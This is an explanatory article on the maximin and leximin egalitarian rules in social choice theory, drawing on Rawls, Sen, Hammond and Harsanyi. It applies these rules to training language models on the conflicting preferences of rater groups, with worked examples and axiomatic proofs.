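# Maximin aggregation: the egalitarian rule in social choice and in training AI on group preferences

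## What the egalitarian rule says and what it is applied to

The egalitarian rule, or maximin, is a rule for making one choice on behalf of many people. It selects the option under which the worst-off person is as well off as possible. The rule comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a society can combine many people's preferences into a single decision. Philosophers and economists have argued about it since around 1970, mostly in connection with income, taxes and the justice of institutions. Since 2024 researchers have also used it to train language models. The people who rate a model's answers often disagree about which is better, and the rule is then to choose the model whose least satisfied group of raters is as satisfied as possible.

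### From many utilities to one choice

Suppose *n* individuals must share one option from a set *X*. The options might be tax systems, hospital sites or replies to a question. The utility $u_i(x)$ is a number for how good option *x* is for individual *i*. An aggregation rule takes all these utilities and returns one option. In work on language models, the "individuals" are usually groups of raters, and $u_i(x)$ is an average within group *i*.

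The utilitarian rule chooses the option with the largest sum of utilities:

$$\max_{x \in X} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)$$

Where the entries are groups of different sizes, one first multiplies each group's utility by its share of the population, so that the sum becomes the average utility per person. The egalitarian rule depends only on the smallest utility that each option produces:

$$\max_{x \in X} \; \min_{i} \; u_i(x)$$

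When two options have the same lowest utility, maximin ranks them equally, even if one of them is better for everybody else. Leximin breaks such ties by sorting each option's utilities from lowest to highest and comparing the second-lowest, then the third-lowest if those also tie, and so on. For example, if three people get utilities (1, 6, 2) from one option and (4, 1, 3) from another, the sorted utilities are (1, 2, 6) and (1, 3, 4). The lowest utilities tie at 1, so leximin compares the second-lowest, 2 and 3, and chooses the second option. It doesn't matter that a different person has the utility of 1 in each case. As the economist Amartya Sen points out in *Equality of What?* (1979), maximin and leximin give priority to positions, such as the worst-off position, and not to particular people.

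All three rules are examples of what Sen calls welfarism, the view that a state of affairs can be judged by its utilities alone. They differ in which comparisons between people they need. Maximin needs level comparisons ("she is worse off than he is"), while the utilitarian rule needs difference comparisons ("she gains more than he loses"). Gilardone's (2011) history, *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, describes a test from a 1974 paper by Sen about when a government should move income from one person to another. The utilitarian rule calls for the transfer whenever the receiver gains more welfare than the giver loses. Maximin calls for it whenever the receiver is the worst-off person and the giver is better off, whatever the sizes of the gain and the loss.

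### A small example

Suppose a language model can give one of three responses, A, B or C, to a prompt on which two groups disagree. Group 1 is 80% of the population and group 2 is 20%.

| Response | Utility for group 1 (80%) | Utility for group 2 (20%) | Average per person | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 5 |

The utilitarian rule picks A, with an average of 8, and group 2 gets nothing. Maximin picks C. It does not use the 80% and 20% shares, so it would still pick C if group 2 were one person in a million. The utilitarian choice would change to C if the groups counted equally, because C would then average 6, while A and B would each average 5.

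A language model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt, so its output can be a lottery between responses. Suppose the model gives C with probability *p* and B otherwise. Group 1's expected value is then 7*p*, and group 2's is 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 5*p*. Lowering *p* from 1 helps group 2, which is worse off under C, and the two groups are equal when 7*p* = 10 − 5*p*. This gives *p* = 5/6 and an expected value of 35/6, about 5.83, for each group.

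Mixing in A would not improve on this, because group 1 gains only 3 for every 5 that group 2 loses when probability shifts from C to A, but gains 7 for the same loss when it shifts from B to C.

The lottery raises the lowest expected utility from 5 to 5.83 but lowers the average per person from 6.6 to 5.83. The equality holds only in expectation, because one time in six the model gives B and group 1 gets nothing.

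### Rawls, Sen and Wald

Writers on AI often call maximin "Rawlsian", which is only partly right. The American philosopher John Rawls put the worst-off at the centre of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but his difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* summarizes it, the principle requires economic inequalities to leave the least advantaged better off than any alternative economic system would. Other requirements limit it, above all equal basic liberties, which Rawls does not allow a society to trade for economic gain. Rawls also measures advantage by an index of primary goods rather than by utilities. Primary goods are things he presumes every rational person wants: rights, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

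Sen formulated the version in utilities in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He had taught a course on social justice at Harvard in 1968 with Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow, and he later recalled that he was the only one of the three to defend comparisons of utility between people in the course. According to Gilardone, Sen nevertheless kept attaching Rawls's name to the utility rule until 1979. In his lecture that year, Sen remarked that people often attributed the criterion of the worst-off person's utility to Rawls, though Rawls himself did not.

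Two cases in the same lecture show that the choice of measure changes who gets what. In the first, some people have expensive tastes and need champagne and caviar to reach the utility that others get from a sandwich and beer. Leximin in utilities gives them more income, but the difference principle does not, because it does not take into account how much satisfaction people get from their goods. In the second, a disabled person gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income, and the two must divide a fixed sum. The utilitarian rule gives the disabled person less, and leximin gives them more. The difference principle makes no adjustment for the disability, a result that Sen calls hard.

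Training on raters' preferences applies maximin to utility, as Sen's version does, because a rater's choice between two responses is evidence of what she likes, not of which goods she holds. It therefore has the champagne problem too. A group that dislikes nearly everything the model could write will have the lowest utility under most policies, so maximin will shift the model towards that group's preferences, whatever the reason for the dislike.

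Maximin is also the name of a different rule, from decision theory, for one person who must act without knowing the true state of the world. The person compares the worst outcomes of the available actions and takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule's best-known source is the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), treats it as the proposal of one of two schools of thought about rational choice under uncertainty, a problem that first drew wide attention in the mid-1940s.

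The rule for choice under uncertainty uses the same formula, with states of the world in place of people, but it applies to a different situation. If the columns of the table above are two states of the world, only one of them will come true, and a chooser who learns that the first has an 80% chance has a good reason to take A. If the columns are groups, both are real at once, and A leaves a fifth of the population with 0 for certain. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the equity criterion and the rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and sets out to defend the first without relying on the second. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, quotes Rawls's concession that the rule for uncertainty is not, in general, a suitable guide, and explains that he found it useful only for thinking about one unusual imagined choice, in which people settle the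 principles of their society without knowing who they will be.

### How preference training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of good responses. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Preference training, whose standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from this policy and takes three steps.

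Developers begin by collecting comparisons. A rater sees a prompt *x* with two responses and marks the better one. Raters find this much easier than describing what makes a response good, but the mark shows only which response they preferred, not by how much.

Next, developers fit a reward model, which gives each response *y* to the prompt a score $r(x, y)$ that stands in for utility. The link between scores and marks is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring *y* to *y′* is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

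$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of 1 raises the chance of preferring the higher-reward response to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every response's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

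Finally, developers train the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new probability and its probability under the reference policy. The strength β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that change. If the policy could take any form, the best one would multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale the results to sum to one. At β = 1, a response whose reward is 1 higher than another's becomes about 2.7 times more likely relative to it. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice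 Perspectives*, that a seemingly minor error in the reward model can become a large one in the policy.

### Why one pooled reward model averages

The standard method pools the marks of all raters and fits a single reward model, as though every disagreement were noise around one right answer. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, the paper that brought the egalitarian rule into this kind of training, write out what happens when the raters belong to groups with different preferences. If group *g* supplies a share $\eta_g$ of the marks and prefers *y* to *y′* with probability $P_g$, the data show only the mixture:

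$$P(y \succ y') = \sum_g \eta_g \, P_g(y \succ y')$$

In the running example, suppose each group answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with its utilities as rewards. Group 1 then prefers A to C with probability σ(3), or 95%, and group 2 does so with probability σ(−5), or under 1%. In the pooled data, A beats C 76% of the time. A reward model fitted to these data would be the same whether everyone mildly prefers A or a large group loves it and a small one gets nothing from it.

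With unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, the pooled reward is about 1.9 for A, 1.0 for C and 0 for B. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a one-in-three chance, so that group 2's expected utility is 5. Training on the pooled reward at β = 1 raises A's probability to 63% and cuts group 2's expected utility to 2.3. At β = 0.2, A's probability reaches 98% and group 2's expected utility falls below 0.1, although no rater asked for this outcome and the developer need not have intended it.

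The pooled model averages choice probabilities rather than utilities, so it can disagree with the utilitarian rule, although the two agree in the example. Suppose A were actively harmful to group 2, with a utility of −10 instead of 0. A's average utility would fall from 8 to 6, below C's 6.6, and the utilitarian rule would switch to C. The pooled data would hardly change, because group 2 already rejected A almost every time. Halpern and colleagues describe this more generally. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two populations can produce identical pooled comparisons and still differ in which response has the higher average utility.

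They explain that the pooled reward tracks an eighteenth-century voting rule. Given unlimited data and a score that can be set independently for each response, it ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Borda scores tend to favour compromises over polarising options, but a large enough majority can still outweigh that tendency. In the example, A scores 0.78 and C scores 0.52, even though C is nobody's last choice.

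Some developers go further and replace the marks on each pair with the majority's preference before fitting a model. Every pair then shows group 1's preference, and group 2's judgements disappear from the data.

### The decisions in order

Keeping a separate reward for each group and maximising the lowest one avoids this averaging, but the formula leaves most of the work to whoever applies it. A developer has to settle, roughly in this order:

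1. Whether the worst-off should have absolute priority. Choosing C over A costs four-fifths of the people 3 each and gives the remaining fifth 5 each.
2. Which groups count. Maximin protects only the groups on its list. If group 2's utility of 5 from C were an average of people at 10 and people at 0, the calculation would not register the zeros.
3. What makes a 5 for one group equal to a 5 for another. Halving all of group 1's numbers leaves its ranking of the responses as it was, yet the best lottery then mixes C with A instead of with B.
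4. Whether lotteries are acceptable, and how strong the KL penalty should be.
5. What to improve during training. Some methods raise the lowest expected reward. Others reduce the worst-group loss, the largest average training loss among the groups, and the group with the largest loss need not be the one with the lowest utility.
6. Whether the model may know which group is asking. If it may, it can give A to group 1 and B to group 2, and each gets 10.
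7. How to check the result. The reward is only a stand-in for utility, so a higher lowest reward at the end of training is not yet evidence that the least satisfied group is better off; for that, someone has to ask people in the group who took no part in the training.

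## The axioms that single out maximin and leximin

Adopting maximin commits a developer to more than preferring C to A does, because it settles every case in advance, including many that nobody has looked at. Social choice theorists examine such a rule by breaking it into axioms, short conditions on a ranking of options, and proving which rules satisfy all of them. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the rule that follows, so a developer who dislikes the rule can work out which axiom to give up.

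### The conditions

Let $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ be the list of utilities that an option gives to *n* people, so A is (10, 0), B is (0, 10) and C is (7, 5). $u \succeq v$ means that society ranks *u* at least as high as *v*, $u \succ v$ that it ranks *u* strictly higher, and $u \sim v$ that it ranks them equally. The ranking must be an ordering, meaning that it compares every pair of lists and is transitive (if $u \succeq v$ and $v \succeq w$, then $u \succeq w$). Most of the proofs below rely on transitivity.

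The entries have to stand for people's interests. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Sen treats leximin as a way to settle conflicts of interest and denies that it makes sense as a way to combine people's opinions about what is good for society. A rater's mark may express an interest, if she prefers a response because it suits her, or an opinion, if she prefers it because she thinks it is more accurate or safer for other people. When the marks are opinions, there is no obvious reason to give priority to the group whose opinion does worst.

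Anonymity means that it does not matter who gets which utility. If *v* is a rearrangement of *u*, then $u \sim v$, so A ties with B. This is easy to accept for individuals, although Sen warns of trouble where personal liberty is at stake. It is a stronger demand for groups, because it treats a group with 80% of the population as interchangeable with one that has 20%, and this can change what leximin picks. A and B tie when leximin compares the utilities of groups. If it instead compares the utilities of individuals in a population of five, A gives (10, 10, 10, 10, 0) and B gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 10), and leximin prefers A because its second-lowest utility is 10 instead of 0.

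The two Pareto conditions concern changes that make nobody worse off. Under weak Pareto, $u \succ v$ if $u_i > v_i$ for every *i*, so (3, 6) is better than (2, 5). Under strong Pareto, $u \succ v$ if $u_i \ge v_i$ for every *i* and $u_i > v_i$ for at least one, so (2, 9) is also better than (2, 5). Maximin satisfies only the weak condition. It ranks (2, 9) and (2, 5) equally because the lowest utility in both is 2, so a developer who follows it may end up with (2, 5) even when (2, 9) is available and would make nobody worse off.

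This failure matters less when the developer can use lotteries. Suppose C improves from (7, 5) to (9, 5). The improvement makes no difference to maximin if the model must give a single response. But with a lottery, the developer can pass part of group 1's gain on to group 2 by giving B more often. The best mixture of C and B now gives each group an average of 6.43 instead of 5.83.

Separability means that people who get the same utility from both options do not influence the choice between them. For two affected people and one unaffected person, the condition is

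$$(a, b, k) \succeq (c, d, k) \iff (a, b, k') \succeq (c, d, k')$$

for any *k* and *k′*. Maximin violates it. Compare (3, 8, *k*) with (5, 6, *k*). If *k* is 10, maximin prefers the second list, whose lowest utility is 5 instead of 3. If *k* is 1, both lists have a lowest utility of 1 and maximin ties them. Leximin passes over the shared 1 and still prefers the second list. In preference training, the third person could be a group that dislikes every response equally. As long as that group is at the bottom, maximin is indifferent between all the responses, whatever they do to the other groups.

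Continuity rules out sudden reversals. If the lists $v^1, v^2, \dots$ approach $v$, and $u \succeq v^k$ for every $k$, then $u \succeq v$. Likewise, if $v^k \succeq u$ for every $k$, then $v \succeq u$. Leximin violates this condition. It prefers every list in the sequence (2.1, 5), (2.01, 5), (2.001, 5), … to (2, 9), but it prefers (2, 9) to the sequence's limit, (2, 5). An error of a thousandth in one estimate can therefore reverse the ranking of two very different options. Maximin ranks (2, 5) and (2, 9) as tied. Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2013), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, suggest that maximin's robustness to small errors helps explain why applied work uses it so widely.

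Hammond equity, which takes its name from the economist Peter Hammond, applies when only two people are affected. If the worse-off one gains, the better-off one loses, and the worse-off one remains worse off, then the change is at least no loss to society:

$$v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j \ \text{ and } \ u_k = v_k \text{ for everyone else} \;\Rightarrow\; u \succeq v$$

The move from A to C is a change of this kind, because group 2 rises from 0 to 5 while group 1 falls from 10 to 7. So is a move from (0, 1000) to (0.001, 0.002). In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) compare Hammond equity with the older Pigou-Dalton principle, which approves a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one when the gain equals the loss. Hammond equity sets no limit on how large the loss may be relative to the gain, which they call controversial.

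| Condition | Maximin | Leximin | Utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak Pareto | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong Pareto | no | yes | yes |
| Separability | no | yes | yes |
| Continuity | yes | no | yes |
| Hammond equity | yes | yes | no |

### Hammond's theorem

In 1976 Hammond proved that leximin is the only ordering that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. It is easy to check that leximin satisfies all three, but harder to show that no other ordering does.

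Sen gives a short proof for two people, which in terms of utilities runs as follows. Take any two lists and use anonymity to write each from lowest to highest. If the lists are now identical, they tie. If one list is at least as high in both positions and higher in one, strong Pareto ranks it first, as leximin does. The only case left is a conflict, in which *u* has the higher minimum and *v* the higher maximum:

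$$v_1 < u_1 \le u_2 < v_2$$

Let *z* be a third list, with $z_1 < z_2$, that is slightly below *u* in both positions but still has $z_1 > v_1$. Strong Pareto gives $u \succ z$. Hammond equity gives $z \succeq v$, because moving from *v* to *z* raises the lower utility and reduces the higher one. By transitivity, $u \succ v$. For C and A, the sorted lists are (5, 7) and (0, 10), and *z* can be (4, 6). C beats (4, 6), which is at least as good as A, so C beats A.

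With more people, one applies Hammond equity repeatedly. To show that (2, 4, 5) is better than (1, 9, 9), lower the better-off people one at a time:

$$(1, 9, 9) \preceq (1.3, 3, 9) \preceq (1.6, 3, 4) \prec (2, 4, 5)$$

Each of the first two steps takes several units from one better-off person and gives the worst-off person 0.3. The last step uses strong Pareto. With a million better-off people, the argument would need a million such steps, but Hammond equity sets no minimum gain, so each step can give the worst-off person a millionth of even a tiny gain. If two lists agree in their lowest positions, the same argument starts at the first position where they differ.

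Sen thinks the case for leximin is strongest with two people, and that its least acceptable feature appears when the rule is extended to many. In the chain above, the third person stays at 9 while the second falls from 9 to 3, and Hammond equity approves the step regardless of the third person's level. The many-person form of the condition therefore includes separability as well as a view about two-person conflicts. Sen proves that these two conditions are enough to let one person's interest prevail over everyone else's in a community of any size, provided that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities from those two. Each condition looks mild, and neither is about a conflict between one person and many.

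He also identifies a property that every user of leximin accepts, which he calls binary build-up. Suppose a change keeps everyone in the same order from worst-off to best-off, and take a set of pairs of people that together include the whole community. If the change is an improvement for each pair considered alone, then it is an improvement for the community. The utilitarian rule does not have this property. Suppose a change takes three people from (0, 10, 10) to (5, 7, 7). The worst-off person and either of the others gain 2 between them, so the change is an improvement for each of these pairs. But all three together lose 1, because the pairwise comparisons count the worst-off person's gain of 5 twice and each loss of 3 once. In the running example, group 1 has four members for every member of group 2, so leximin in effect counts each group 2 member's gain of 5 four times, each time against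 a different group 1 member's loss of 3.

### Maximin from continuity and weak Pareto

If we replace strong Pareto with weak Pareto and add continuity, maximin is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms (anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and Hammond equity).

Suppose that *u* has a higher minimum than *v*, as (2, 4, 5) has compared with (1, 9, 9). Construct a list *w* that improves on *v* for everyone, but whose minimum is still below that of *u*, and give everyone except the worst-off person the same high utility. Here *w* could be (1.2, 10, 10). Then construct *z* by raising the worst-off person slightly and lowering everyone else to a level below the minimum of *u*, for example (1.4, 1.6, 1.6). This gives the chain

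$$u \succ z \succeq w \succ v$$

Weak Pareto supplies the first and last comparisons and Hammond equity the one in the middle, so $u \succ v$.

The minimums may also be equal, as in (2, 5) and (2, 9). If 1/*k* is added to both utilities in (2, 5), the new list has the higher minimum and beats (2, 9) for every *k*. The new list approaches (2, 5) as *k* grows, so continuity requires (2, 5) to be at least as good as (2, 9). The same argument with the lists exchanged gives the opposite comparison, so they tie. But strong Pareto requires (2, 9) to be better. Anyone who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity therefore has to choose between continuity and strong Pareto.

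Maximin's continuity is useful in training a model, because a training objective has to be a number and the lowest utility can serve as that number. No real-valued function of the utilities ranks all lists as leximin does, so a developer who wants leximin has to maximise the lowest utility first, then maximise the second-lowest among the policies that tie on the lowest, within some tolerance.

The middle step of the proof compares only lists in which one person is worst off and everyone else is equal, so a weaker version of Hammond equity, restricted to such lists, would be enough to derive maximin with the other three axioms. Egalitarians might object to the full condition because it supports a move from (1, 10, 100) to (2, 3, 100), although the middle person falls much further behind the top and the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, rises from 0.59 to 0.62. Sen makes the general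 point that narrowing the gap between two people reduces inequality more clearly when they are the whole community than when others are present. The restricted condition avoids this objection because it supports only changes that bring the worst-off person closer to everybody else.

### What a rule may know about utility

The other route to leximin starts from the information in the utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, state each assumption about this information as an invariance axiom, which requires society to rank the options the same way under any two sets of utilities that carry the same usable information. If only level comparisons are meaningful, the ranking must stay the same when every utility $u_i$ is replaced with $\varphi(u_i)$, where $\varphi$ is any increasing function that is the same for everyone. If only difference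 comparisons are meaningful, it must stay the same when every $u_i$ is replaced with $a_i + b u_i$, where the constant $a_i$ can differ between people but the positive factor $b$ is the same for everyone.

The running example, with both groups counted equally, shows that each rule survives one kind of change and not the other.

| Utilities | A | B | C | Maximin picks | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
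| Original | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (7, 5) | C | C |
| All squared | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | (49, 25) | C | A and B |
| 10 added for group 2 | (10, 10) | (0, 20) | (7, 15) | A | C |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one group's comparisons leaves exactly this added constant open.

If utilities cannot be compared between people, Kenneth Arrow's theorem leaves only dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always decide. D'Aspremont and Gevers therefore allow one kind of comparison at a time. They assume strong Pareto and anonymity, and that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities from those two. If only differences in utility are comparable, these conditions leave only the utilitarian rule. If only levels are comparable, adding separability and a minimal equity condition leaves only leximin. The utilitarian rule also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so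 the choice between the two rules depends only on the invariance axiom, which specifies the comparisons allowed.

D'Aspremont and Gevers adapt their short proof of the utilitarian half from the mathematician John Milnor. The lists (2, 8) and (4, 6), for example, have the same sum. Since each person's constant is arbitrary, subtracting 2 from the first entry of both lists and 6 from the second doesn't change how the lists rank. This leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0), which tie by anonymity, so the original lists tie as well. The same steps work for any two lists with equal sums, and the Pareto axiom then implies that a list with a larger sum ranks above one with a smaller sum.

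The argument for leximin starts with conflicts in which the same person is worse off under both options, such as (5, 7) against (0, 10). An increasing function can map four ascending numbers to any other four, for instance 0, 5, 7 and 10 to 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 1000. If only the order of the levels matters, society must therefore decide (0.001, 0.002) against (0, 1000) in the same way as (5, 7) against (0, 10). The two options cannot tie, because (4, 7) would then also tie with (0, 10), and hence with (5, 7), which violates strong Pareto. So either the worse-off person wins every such conflict or the better-off person does. Separability extends this result to conflicts with bystanders, and the minimal equity condition excludes leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off.

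Here the absolute priority of the worst-off comes from having too little information to limit it, not from a strong feeling for equality. D'Aspremont and Gevers considered this lack of information unrealistic. They asked whether a planner might choose leximin because information about levels is easier to collect than information about differences, and concluded that levels are not really easier once one allows any comparisons between people. They thought the natural assumption was that both levels and differences are comparable. The permitted changes then replace each $u_i$ with $a + b u_i$, where *a* and the positive *b* are the same for everyone.

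Gevers and Robert Deschamps worked out in 1978 which rules are possible under that assumption. Their result, as d'Aspremont and Gevers report it in their 2002 chapter, requires strong Pareto, separability, more than two people, and a symmetry condition, which says that any two people have at least one conflict that society regards as a tie. The rule must then be leximin, leximax or a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights, though the result doesn't determine how a weighted sum breaks ties. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal, and adding continuity excludes leximin and leximax.

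The theorem rules out any compromise between leximin and the utilitarian sum. For example, a rule that counts the worst-off person double violates separability, because it can rank a transfer between two people as an improvement when an unaffected third person is the best off and as a loss when she is the worst off. D'Aspremont and Gevers still see merit in rules that weight people by rank, since these avoid the standard objections to both leximin and the utilitarian rule.

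### A derivation from non-interference

Lombardi and colleagues reach both egalitarian rules without an axiom about equality. They begin with an idea from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, that society should not act against a person over something that affects nobody else. Suppose society prefers *u* to *v*. One person then loses some utility under both options, through bad luck or carelessness, and everyone else's utilities stay as they were. If she is still better off under the first option, society must not switch to a strict preference for the second, because that would punish her on top of her loss. In symbols, if $u \succ v$, and *u′* and *v′* differ from *u* and *v* only by a loss to person *i* in each, then

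$$u'_i > v'_i \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not } v' \succ u'$$

Lombardi and colleagues call this the weak harm principle. Leximin is the only ordering that satisfies it along with anonymity and strong Pareto, and maximin is the only one that satisfies it along with anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity.

In the running example, the axioms require society to prefer the more equal option C, (7, 5), to B, (0, 10). Suppose instead that society preferred B. If group 2 then lost 4 under B and 1 under C, the options would become (0, 6) and (7, 4). Group 2 would still prefer B, so society could not switch to C. But anonymity makes (7, 4) as good as (4, 7), which is better than (0, 6) for both groups, so Pareto requires society to prefer C. This contradiction rules out a preference for B. A tie is also impossible, because B would then beat a slightly worse version of C, such as (6.9, 4.9), and the same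 argument would apply.

Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani proposed an earlier, stronger version of the principle, which implies Hammond equity if one assumes anonymity and a complete ranking. The weak version does not, since a rule that counts how many people reach a decent standard of living satisfies anonymity and the weak harm principle but violates Hammond equity. Without anonymity, the weak principle even allows a ranking that follows one person's utility and uses a second person's only to break ties. Lombardi and colleagues therefore attribute much of the egalitarian result to anonymity.

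The weak harm principle does resemble Hammond equity in ignoring how much people have at stake. Before the loss, B was worth 5 more than C to group 2, and afterwards it is worth only 2 more. That change gives anyone who weighs gains against losses a reason to reconsider that has nothing to do with punishing group 2, so a utilitarian can reject the principle without being hostile to personal freedom.

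### Does Hammond equity assume the conclusion?

The utilitarian rule also satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, so in Hammond's theorem only Hammond equity distinguishes leximin from it. Critics object that this axiom assumes the conclusion. When two people's interests conflict, it favors the worse-off person however little they gain and however much the other person loses, and the other axioms only extend this priority to ties and larger groups.

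The axiom can be limited to people who are really deprived, but a theorem by Bertil Tungodden, which d'Aspremont and Gevers report, shows that some natural limits still lead to leximin when combined with strong Pareto and anonymity. Suppose priority applies only to people below half of the average utility in one of the two options. Nobody is that badly off in (9, 10) or (8, 20), so the limited axiom does not rank them directly. In a third option, (8.5, 100), the first person is far below half of the average. The limited axiom makes (9, 10) at least as good as (8.5, 100), and Pareto makes (8.5, 100) better than (8, 20), so by transitivity (9, 10) is better than (8, 20). The result depends on how one defines deprivation, and it fails if the threshold is the median instead of a fraction of the average.

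Defenders answer that calling the gain tiny and the loss enormous assumes we can compare gains and losses between people. Sen argues that if only levels of utility are comparable, this objection has no meaning, and a preference for the worse-off person is then much more persuasive. The objection weakens as our idea of differences in welfare becomes vaguer. He grants that where differences are comparable the conflict is real, and that one may reasonably side with the person who has more to lose. Even without such comparisons, he doubts that one person should prevail against a billion.

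This answer is of little use to someone training a language model. A policy produces lotteries over responses, and maximising a group's expected reward treats differences as meaningful, since a 50% chance of 10 then counts as much as 5 for certain. If only levels mattered, squaring every utility would change nothing. Squaring doesn't change which single response maximin chooses, but it does change the best lottery. Before squaring, the best lottery gives C five times in six. After squaring, it is an even chance of A or B, which gives each group an expected 50, and no lottery that includes C gives both groups as much. A developer who maximises the lowest expected reward therefore needs more than levels. If levels are comparable between groups and differences are meaningful within each group, then differences are comparable between groups too. The developer can see that group 2 gains five and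 group 1 loses three in moving from A to C, and needs a moral reason for giving group 2's gain priority even when group 1's loss is much larger.

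## Choosing without knowing who you will be: Rawls, Harsanyi and the role of chance

One attempt to supply that reason starts from self-interest. Suppose people have to agree on the principles of their society before they know their own place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", as Rawls calls it, nobody knows whether she is rich or poor, which talents she has or what she wants from life. Everyone looks after her own interests, but nobody can deliberately choose principles that favour her, because she doesn't know which ones would. Rawls calls this imagined situation the original position and argues that principles are just if people would agree on them there.

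The device also works for the two groups of raters. A person must choose between A, B and C without knowing which group she will belong to. For her, the columns of the table are possible states of the world, so the question about distribution becomes a question about risk. If maximin were the rational way to choose under this risk, that would be an argument for applying it to the groups too. Rawls and Harsanyi both start from this kind of ignorance, but they disagree about how a rational person would choose.

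### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls accepts that maximin is a poor rule for most risky choices, but he thinks it can be sensible under three conditions. The chooser must have good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, she must care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the other options must have outcomes that she could hardly accept. He thinks the original position meets all three conditions, because the parties know almost nothing about probabilities, his principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, and a utilitarian society might take away some people's basic liberties.

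Rawls illustrates the rule with a choice between three decisions whose results, in hundreds of dollars, depend on which of three circumstances holds. The last column, which he does not include, gives each decision's average result if the three circumstances are equally likely.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.3 |
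| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.3 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 |

Maximin and maximising the average both lead to the third decision, so the table gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other. Harsanyi objects more generally that maximin leads to reasonable choices only where maximising expected utility would lead to much the same ones.

Whether the second condition holds depends on what the numbers measure. Rawls points out that his are amounts of money, not utilities, and a person can care little about money above a certain amount. Suppose the 10, 7 and 5 in the running example were quantities of some good, with utilities of 5.4, 5.3 and 5. Then A would average 4.3 per person and C 5.2, so the utilitarian rule would also pick C. If the numbers are already utilities, as a reward model's scores are supposed to be, then 10 is worth much more than 5 to the person who gets it, and the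 condition fails.

The first condition is doubtful too, because a developer often knows roughly how large the groups are. She could hide the sizes from the imagined chooser, arguing that a group's size shouldn't determine how well the model serves it. But that is a moral judgement she would be building into the veil, not deriving from it.

Rawls later gave the first condition only a minor role, and he said that the resemblance between the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty and the difference principle was misleading.

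### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had used a similar device in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls's first version in 1957. His chooser assumes that she has the same chance, 1/*n*, of taking the place of each person, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances, and she maximises her expected utility:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)$$

This is the average utility of the population, so in the running example she chooses A. If she instead had an equal chance, behind the veil, of being in each group, she would choose C. The developer therefore has to decide whether the chooser has an equal chance of being each person or of being in each group before addressing the disagreement about risk.

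Rawls objects that nothing known about the society supports assuming equal chances. The assumption rests only on the idea that all possibilities are equally likely when there is no evidence. He thinks people would discount such probabilities when making a choice this important, which they would also have to justify to their descendants.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose someone is offered a choice between two free bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and the other paying $100 if the candidate loses. If she takes the first, she acts as though the candidate's chance of winning is at least a half, and if she takes the second, as though it is at most a half. A person who follows maximin likewise acts as though the worst outcome were certain or nearly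 so. Rawls comes close to this description when he says his principles are those a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign him his place in society, although he denies that the parties should believe in such an enemy.

How much pessimism maximin requires depends on the case. C is better than A for anyone who thinks she has more than a 37.5% chance of being in group 2, which is hardly extreme. If A gave group 1 a utility of 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 99.5%, and maximin would still pick C.

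Harsanyi adds that equal chances can express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the outset. He also reverses the point about descendants, arguing that if there had really been an original position, everyone except the worst-off could complain about an ancestor who gave the worst-off undue priority.

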